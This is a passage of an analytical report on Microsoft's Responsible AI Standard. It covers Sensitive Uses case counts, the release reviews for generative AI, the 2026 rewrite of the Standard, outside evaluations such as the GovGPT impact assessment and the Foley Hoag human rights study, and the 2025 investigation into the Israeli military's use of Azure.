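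Cowork, however, doesn't fit the three triggers well. Microsoft says it qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities", but none of the triggers mentions autonomy, and arranging a meeting doesn't usually threaten anyone's health, rights or life opportunities. Microsoft similarly said it reviewed Copilot Voice because voice and audio brought new risks. The program now also seems to take cases because the technology is new, though perhaps both teams could have named a trigger if asked, since almost any general-purpose assistant could be misused in a way that meets one.

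### How many cases

Microsoft has published counts for different periods, some of which overlap.

| Period | Sensitive Uses cases | What Microsoft said about them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600 | Almost 150 came after June 2022 | Microsoft, 2023 |
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% involved generative AI | Microsoft, 2024 |
| 2019 to the 2024 report | Over 900 | No breakdown for the whole period | Microsoft, 2024 |
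| 2024 | No total given | 77% involved generative AI | Microsoft, 2025 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | Over 30% involved agents or autonomy; nearly 30% were custom solutions for customers | Microsoft, 2026 |
| 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 | No breakdown for the whole period | Microsoft, 2026 |

The missing total for 2024 can be estimated roughly. If the count of 900 ended around the close of 2023, about 1,000 more cases arrived by June 2026. About 450 of those came in the last twelve months, which leaves about 550 for the previous eighteen, or about 370 a year. On these figures, the caseload has grown steadily from 300 in 2023 to more than 450 in the latest year.

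Custom solutions are systems that Microsoft builds for a particular customer. Of the custom-solution cases in 2025–26, nearly 21% (about 28) concerned healthcare and life sciences and 10% (about 14) concerned financial services, which are only small numbers for a year across Microsoft. These are two of the fields where the life-opportunities trigger should apply most often, but the figures exclude Microsoft's standard products and anything that customers build for themselves.

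In its three transparency reports, Microsoft doesn't say how many cases it approved, changed or refused. It is also unclear how many submissions led to a full review. In the Copilot for Security case, the Sensitive Uses team first had to confirm that the product met the criteria, which suggests that some submissions do not meet them. Yet in 2026 Microsoft used "submissions" and "reviews" for the same 450 cases. The totals also start in 2019, so they exclude the 2018 police case, the one refusal that Microsoft regularly cites.

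### A second review for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, added to the Sensitive Uses caseload. It also led Microsoft in 2023 to write a separate set of requirements for generative products, based on the Standard, and to create a second review for them. Microsoft described the procedure in 2024. A team identifies the risks of its product, measures them, and puts safeguards in place. Senior experts then check the work before release and can require more.

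A system gets a Sensitive Uses review because of what it might do to people, whether or not it is generative. The release review covers generative products generally, including many that meet none of the Sensitive Uses triggers, and a product can go through both. Teams submitted more than 1,300 cases for release review in 2024, according to Microsoft, and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure is more than five times the number of Sensitive Uses cases in the same twelve months.

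Microsoft could hardly handle that many cases through long conversations with each team. In 2024 it introduced an internal workflow tool that gathered the Standard's requirements in one place, with a dashboard showing which teams had completed them. Microsoft later automated some of the sorting, so employees now answer a few factual questions about a product and the system directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it has also added quality checks on the results.

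This could make it harder for a team under deadline pressure to play down its own product's risks. For example, whether a product generates speech is less open to interpretation than whether it might restrict someone's rights. But the effect depends largely on the questions, which Microsoft does not list in its report. Microsoft also describes the routing only as part of the release reviews, so a team may still have to recognise a Sensitive Use for itself.

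Microsoft did introduce central screening for practices prohibited by the European Union's AI Act. The prohibitions began to apply in February 2025 and include social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour. Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions to find out whether any existing system might be involved in a prohibited practice, and experts reviewed the answers. The questions remain in the workflow tool for new systems. Microsoft also created new Restricted Uses to match the law, which reveals part of the unpublished list.

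The Emerging Technologies program deals with risks that the rules don't yet cover. According to Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI launched it in 2025 to examine new capabilities such as memory, which lets a system retain information about its users, and agents that can operate a computer. The Sensitive Uses team was already doing this work in 2024, when it drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents. The team looks for patterns in its cases, consults researchers, and gives product teams early advice, some of which later becomes formal policy. Products like Cowork may go to the team partly so that it can learn from them before anyone has written a rule.

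### The re-engineered Standard

By 2025 Microsoft had supplemented v2 with the requirements for generative AI, guidance on memory and agents, and a Frontier Governance Framework for advanced models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped rewrite the Standard. To test the new structure, they compared it with more than 100 laws and proposals.

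Microsoft has kept its six principles but now organizes the Standard by what the company does with AI. The Developer Chapter covers technology that Microsoft builds, including custom solutions, and has separate categories for models, platform services and applications. The first requirement in each category is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses require extra assessment.

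The 2026 Standard has core requirements, which apply throughout a category, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a product is an agent or uses a frontier model. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Teams must take steps to stop these chatbots from behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. V2 had no Goal specifically about emotional dependence, although a serious case could have met the trigger for psychological injury. Under the new structure, Microsoft can add a scenario when a new risk appears without changing the rest of the Standard.

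The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, either internally or in its own websites and products. The team must check whether the application is a Sensitive or Restricted Use. A Sensitive Use goes to review, and a Restricted Use can't proceed. This ban is stricter than v2, which set limits on Restricted Uses. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still described them as "subject to specific restrictions".

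Where the risks call for it, a team deploying another company's application must also estimate the likelihood and impact of those risks, record what risk remains after mitigation, and explain in writing why it is going ahead anyway. The 2022 Impact Assessment did not require reviewers to say that the remaining risk was acceptable. Microsoft doesn't say whether the Developer Chapter has the same rule for Microsoft's own products.

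The 2026 Standard keeps the three triggers and still applies them to foreseeable misuse as well as use. Microsoft's summary refers to a "consequential" impact on life opportunities, a qualifier missing from the 2022 template. The word may be shorthand, since Microsoft was already using it in 2023, when v2 was in force. But if the new rules include it, a team could argue that a minor effect on the terms of a loan no longer counts.

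The wording of the new Standard would settle the point, but it is unclear whether Microsoft has published it, as it did with v2. The 2026 report describes the new Standard's structure but does not reproduce the text or link to it.

The Impact Assessment's current status is also uncertain. Teams were still using it in April 2025, when Microsoft wrote that the process helped them think through unsupported uses. A year later, in its account of the new Standard, Microsoft referred instead to risk assessments that vary with the technology and to central tools for recording them. Microsoft has most likely moved the form's questions into the workflow tool and divided them among the new requirements, though it may have kept the form under another name. An organisation that copies the 2022 template therefore can't assume that Microsoft's own teams still fill it in.

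## How outsiders have used and judged the framework

The evidence on the Impact Assessment template is better than the evidence on the Sensitive Uses review, although the review has more influence over what Microsoft sells. Anyone can test the template by filling it in, but the review takes place inside Microsoft, so most outsiders who comment on it have only read about it.

### A chatbot for New Zealand's public services

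In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, built a chatbot called GovGPT in partnership with Microsoft. It answered questions about public services in plain language, using text it retrieved from government websites. The project team assessed it using Microsoft's Impact Assessment template, and the completed form later became public under New Zealand's Official Information Act.

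Whitman, Atkinson and Garland write in *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* that the agency wanted a version of the chatbot ready to show at an AI summit on 11 September 2024. Whitman was responsible for information security and AI governance, Atkinson was solutions lead, and Garland was a business analyst. They named two reviewers, a head of AI and a senior lawyer who was also privacy officer. Whāriki, a Māori business network, contributed use cases, so the project had some help from people the chatbot was meant to serve.

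The team answered "no" to all three Sensitive Use triggers. The template has no space for reasons, but elsewhere the team argued that GovGPT referred people to services without advising them and did not allocate resources. This is a weak basis for the first "no", because the first trigger applies if a use "could affect" someone's access to credit or social welfare. One suggested question on GovGPT's opening page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?", and the team expected the system to get some answers wrong. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for support may never apply. GovGPT's first version mostly covered information for small businesses, which makes the answer easier to defend. But the team defined its intended users as anyone in New Zealand, and wrote under Goal T1 that "Decisions will be made about the users, their families, and their business".

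It isn't clear what a "yes" would have led to, because Callaghan Innovation had no Office of Responsible AI to receive a report. The form also doesn't record whether Microsoft, a partner in the project, carried out its own Sensitive Uses review.

Before releasing the form, officials blacked out its most important list of harms, the table of stakeholders, benefits and harms. They cited the part of the Act that protects "free and frank" opinions. Other sections list incorrect or conflicting answers, biases carried over from government websites, and users who trick the system into producing false or harmful statements and then share them. Only one harm, biased information, reached the summary table in section 5, where the team was supposed to collect them all. The team planned to mitigate it by adjusting the chatbot's instructions and, eventually, improving the websites.

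Several other answers fit the system badly.

| Part of the form | The GovGPT team's answer | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal T1, systems that inform decisions | Filled in as relevant in section 2, then marked "no" in section 5 | The team told users not to rely on the answers alone, but still expected people to act on them |
| Goal T3, disclosure of AI | "N/A" in section 2, then "yes" in section 5 | The "N/A" rested partly on there being no audio, yet the team planned spoken answers for the next release |
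| 2.6, task complexity | Moderate | Microsoft's own example of a complex task is generating prose |
| 2.8, deployment environment | Simple | Microsoft's example is a controlled research setting, whereas GovGPT was going on a public website |
| Goal PS1, Microsoft's privacy standard | "Yes", with reference to Callaghan Innovation's own privacy policy | Microsoft's internal standard does not apply to another organisation's staff |

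The team, rather than the template, is responsible for some of these mistakes. A reviewer comparing sections 2 and 5 would have noticed the contradictions, but the sign-off table is blank. The date of the last update is also blank, and one answer still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]" where a list of languages should be. The released form may be a draft that somebody later corrected. If it is the final version, the team filled in most of the form without completing the review.

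### A classroom test of three templates

GovGPT is a single case, and nobody knows what the same team would have written on a different form. Johnson and Heidari (2023) offer a small comparison in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. They noticed that organisations had released many of the best-known templates without any public evaluation, so they tested three of them with 38 students in a university course on AI and society. The templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government's Treasury Board and the US government's council of chief information officers.

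The students worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute online class in March 2023. Team members played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Half the teams assessed a lifelike video chatbot that customers could use for anything, and the other half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants. Each student answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

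Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The students also rated machine learning experts as more responsible for dealing with the problems (4.50, up from 4.24). These shifts are small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. Every team used a template, so the study can't separate the effect of the template from the effect of spending an hour talking about harm.

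Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which has a question on stereotyping under Goal F3. Several students who had used the American form became worried about children, and it was the only one of the three forms with a question about children. People seem to find the harms that a form's questions cover, so omissions matter, such as the absence of children from the 2022 trigger on injury.

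Students who used Microsoft's template complained that the result depended on the "reliability and creativity" of whoever filled it in. One found it better suited to "more fleshed out products" than to ideas, although teams must complete it early. Another couldn't choose a single option for the role of humans, because the product might work in several ways. Three said it gave too little help with mitigation. Microsoft's guide contains prompts on mitigation, but the students had little time to work through it.

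Users of all three forms struggled with the general-purpose chatbot, so the difficulty of assessing a platform isn't unique to Microsoft's template. Canada's form turns the answers into a score that determines which safeguards a system needs, but several students couldn't work out how it did so. Adding a risk score to Microsoft's template therefore wouldn't automatically improve it.

Johnson and Heidari presented the study, which they describe as preliminary, at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their students had the published templates and a one-paragraph description of an imaginary product, but no colleagues to consult, no launch date and no experience of hiring. The study is reasonable evidence about whether newcomers can use the form, but not about whether the form changes what a company builds.

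Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, compared their own template with Microsoft's and three others. They argue that existing templates concentrate on risks and reflect the concerns of particular companies or frameworks, whereas theirs follows legislation and gives benefits equal weight. The GovGPT team's trouble with Microsoft's privacy standard suggests they are right about companies. Their point about benefits is less fair to Microsoft, whose template has a column for each stakeholder's benefits next to the column for harms. They compared documents, including one they had designed, and the comparison doesn't establish which template uncovers more harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) refers to an "abundance" of such tools and lists Microsoft's among them.

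### Commentators, rankings and audits

None of this research examines the Sensitive Uses review. The first commentators on v2 couldn't see the review either, and relied on what Microsoft had published. *Ethical AI 2.0*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised Microsoft for making its rules more concrete and said it remained to be seen how they would work in practice. Current Analysis' *Microsoft Updates Its Responsible AI Standard And Adjusts Its Portfolio*, written by an industry analyst, was a little more sceptical. It called v2 a first step and doubted that such policies would stop governments from misusing AI.

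Company rankings are of limited help in judging the framework. The 2020 Corporate Accountability Index from Ranking Digital Rights, a research group, scored technology companies on their policies and public reporting about privacy and freedom of expression, as Microsoft (2021) noted in a letter to the campaign group Access Now. A good score would reflect what Microsoft disclosed two years before v2 and would give little insight into how it decides individual cases.

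An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, checks whether an organisation has procedures for managing AI, including one for assessing effects on people, and whether staff follow them. The auditor doesn't normally reconsider individual decisions, so a company with a well-run review could be certified even if that review regularly approved the wrong projects.

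### Foley Hoag's assessment and Open MIC's objections

The law firm Foley Hoag had far better access. Its work began with a shareholder resolution filed in June 2021 by a religious order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary. The order wanted an independent study of how Microsoft's business with police, immigration authorities and other government agencies affected human rights. According to Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021), the order was particularly worried about racial inequities. Microsoft agreed to the study that October, and the shareholders withdrew the resolution.

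Microsoft paid for the assessment. Open MIC's *Facing investor pressure, Microsoft agrees to publish independent human rights impact assessment* explains that Foley Hoag would plan the report's structure with the company but keep "editorial control" over its contents. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, had helped develop the resolution.

For *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), Smith, Hart and colleagues studied Microsoft from March 2022 to April 2023. They read its policies and internal documents, spent three days at its headquarters, and interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior Microsoft executives, some of them from the Office of Responsible AI. They didn't read individual contracts, although Biometric Update's *Microsoft rights review of public contracts to include surveillance technology* had reported in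 2021 that the study would cover about 16 of them. They also left out the military because Microsoft thought including it would make the study too broad, and many of the campaigners they spoke to were disappointed.

The assessors applied the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should try to prevent or reduce it, but doesn't have to provide a remedy.

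Smith and colleagues found no case in which Microsoft caused harm. They concluded that Microsoft had "at most" a direct link to what agencies did with Azure, its cloud platform, when it simply licensed the product. They took a stricter view of the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft developed with the New York police. The system combines camera feeds, licence plate readings, arrest reports and other records. They thought Microsoft would have a direct link to any systemic abuses that the system enabled, and they called it a close question whether Microsoft also contributed to them.

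The assessors never mention the Sensitive Uses review. They describe the rest of the Standard in some detail, including the Impact Assessment and the check for Restricted Uses, and they regard its requirements as a formal human rights process. They cite no completed assessments or decided cases, so when they call Microsoft's policies "robust", they are mostly judging the rules as written.

They also wrote that Microsoft had "few internal policies and procedures" to help staff identify human rights risks in a standard way. Microsoft could have the Standard and still lack such policies, because the Standard covers only AI, and some of what Microsoft has supplied to police may not count as AI. The police department says the New York system uses no facial recognition or video analytics. The system also dates from 2012, years before the Sensitive Uses review existed. A similar product today could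 affect the rights of millions of people and might still fall outside the Standard.

Smith and colleagues made 23 recommendations, mostly as things Microsoft "should consider". Four of them bear on the framework or on what the study left out:

- Microsoft could add law enforcement case studies to the Impact Assessment guide, and ask affected people directly about such products.
- The Office of Responsible AI and Microsoft's legal department could look for ways to prevent harmful uses of new technologies such as generative AI without blocking the beneficial ones.
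- For the uses with the greatest risk of serious discrimination, Microsoft could go back to the original checks and find out whether teams had followed the Standard.
- Microsoft could commission further assessments, including one of its business with the military.

The third would come closest to testing the Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether it has carried it out.

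In *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, Open MIC supported the assessment's recommendations but rejected much of its reasoning. Foley Hoag had interviewed Open MIC for the study, but the group otherwise relied on the published report. It mainly objected that the assessors ignored the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. According to B-Tech, a company may contribute to harm if its decisions made the harm possible, if its design or marketing encouraged it, or if the company knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing. By that standard, Microsoft could have contributed to harm through Azure as well as through the New York system.

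Open MIC also objected to Foley Hoag's comparison between cloud platforms and building materials. Foley Hoag had argued that a supplier of bridge parts isn't responsible for everything people do with the bridge. Open MIC replied that the comparison leaves out the business models and particular risks of digital technology. Foley Hoag had partly conceded this, writing that Microsoft's products make surveillance easier and that agencies couldn't build anything as sophisticated on their own.

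Foley Hoag and Open MIC disagree less in practice than the tone suggests. Foley Hoag advised Microsoft to reduce harms whatever its formal responsibility, and to consider helping to remedy them where it had worked closely with an agency. Open MIC thinks Microsoft may be obliged to help remedy them. Microsoft seems not to have published a reply to Open MIC. B-Tech's third test also matters for the Sensitive Uses review, because a review produces a record of what Microsoft knew. If a reviewer warned of a danger and the company went ahead without safeguards, it would be difficult to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

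Microsoft later completed a human rights assessment of generative AI, in the financial year from July 2024 to June 2025. According to Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025), this assessment and a company-wide one "confirmed that our policies are directed at our most salient risks" and pointed to opportunities to improve governance, training and contact with outside groups. Microsoft says it has also published an executive summary of the generative AI assessment. The conclusions in the transparency report are too general to show whether the assessors looked at any Sensitive Uses cases.

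### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025, Microsoft faced the military question that Foley Hoag had set aside. After press reports that Israel's military was using Microsoft technology in Gaza, the company commissioned a review and announced in May that it had found no evidence that the military had used the technology to harm people or had broken the terms of service. In August, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

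The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records and did not open the files of its customer, the Israeli defence ministry. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, they found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions but kept it as a customer.

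A group of 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft shares had already filed a proposal in July for Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks detect misuse by customers. Ekō, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and two other groups argued for the proposal in *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, drawing on press reports, Microsoft's statements and the Foley Hoag assessment. They argued that journalists had found what Microsoft's own checks had missed, and that there was no public sign of the military assessment Foley Hoag had recommended.

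Microsoft restricts government access to facial recognition, whose dangers are obvious, but the groups found its checks on ordinary cloud storage much less consistent. The wording of the Sensitive Use triggers supports this finding. Each trigger begins with the use or misuse of "the AI system", but a store of phone recordings can threaten people's rights without being an AI system. That gap explains only part of the case, because the ministry also used Azure's AI services, including translation. The triggers cover misuse of those services, and Microsoft hasn't said whether a Sensitive Uses review ever considered the ministry's use of them.

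Microsoft's final update on the investigation doesn't mention the Sensitive Uses review. The company says it is improving a separate check it does before signing national security contracts and will review its policies when a project or a political situation changes. Its human rights team is re-examining what should trigger additional checks. Employees can also use a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, to report concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish.

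The contract check could catch cases that the Sensitive Uses review misses, because it applies to national security work whether or not the product involves AI. Microsoft may have its best chance to ask about a risky use before the customer signs, because its privacy commitments prevent it from looking at what customers store. Withdrawing a service later may not stop the use. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.
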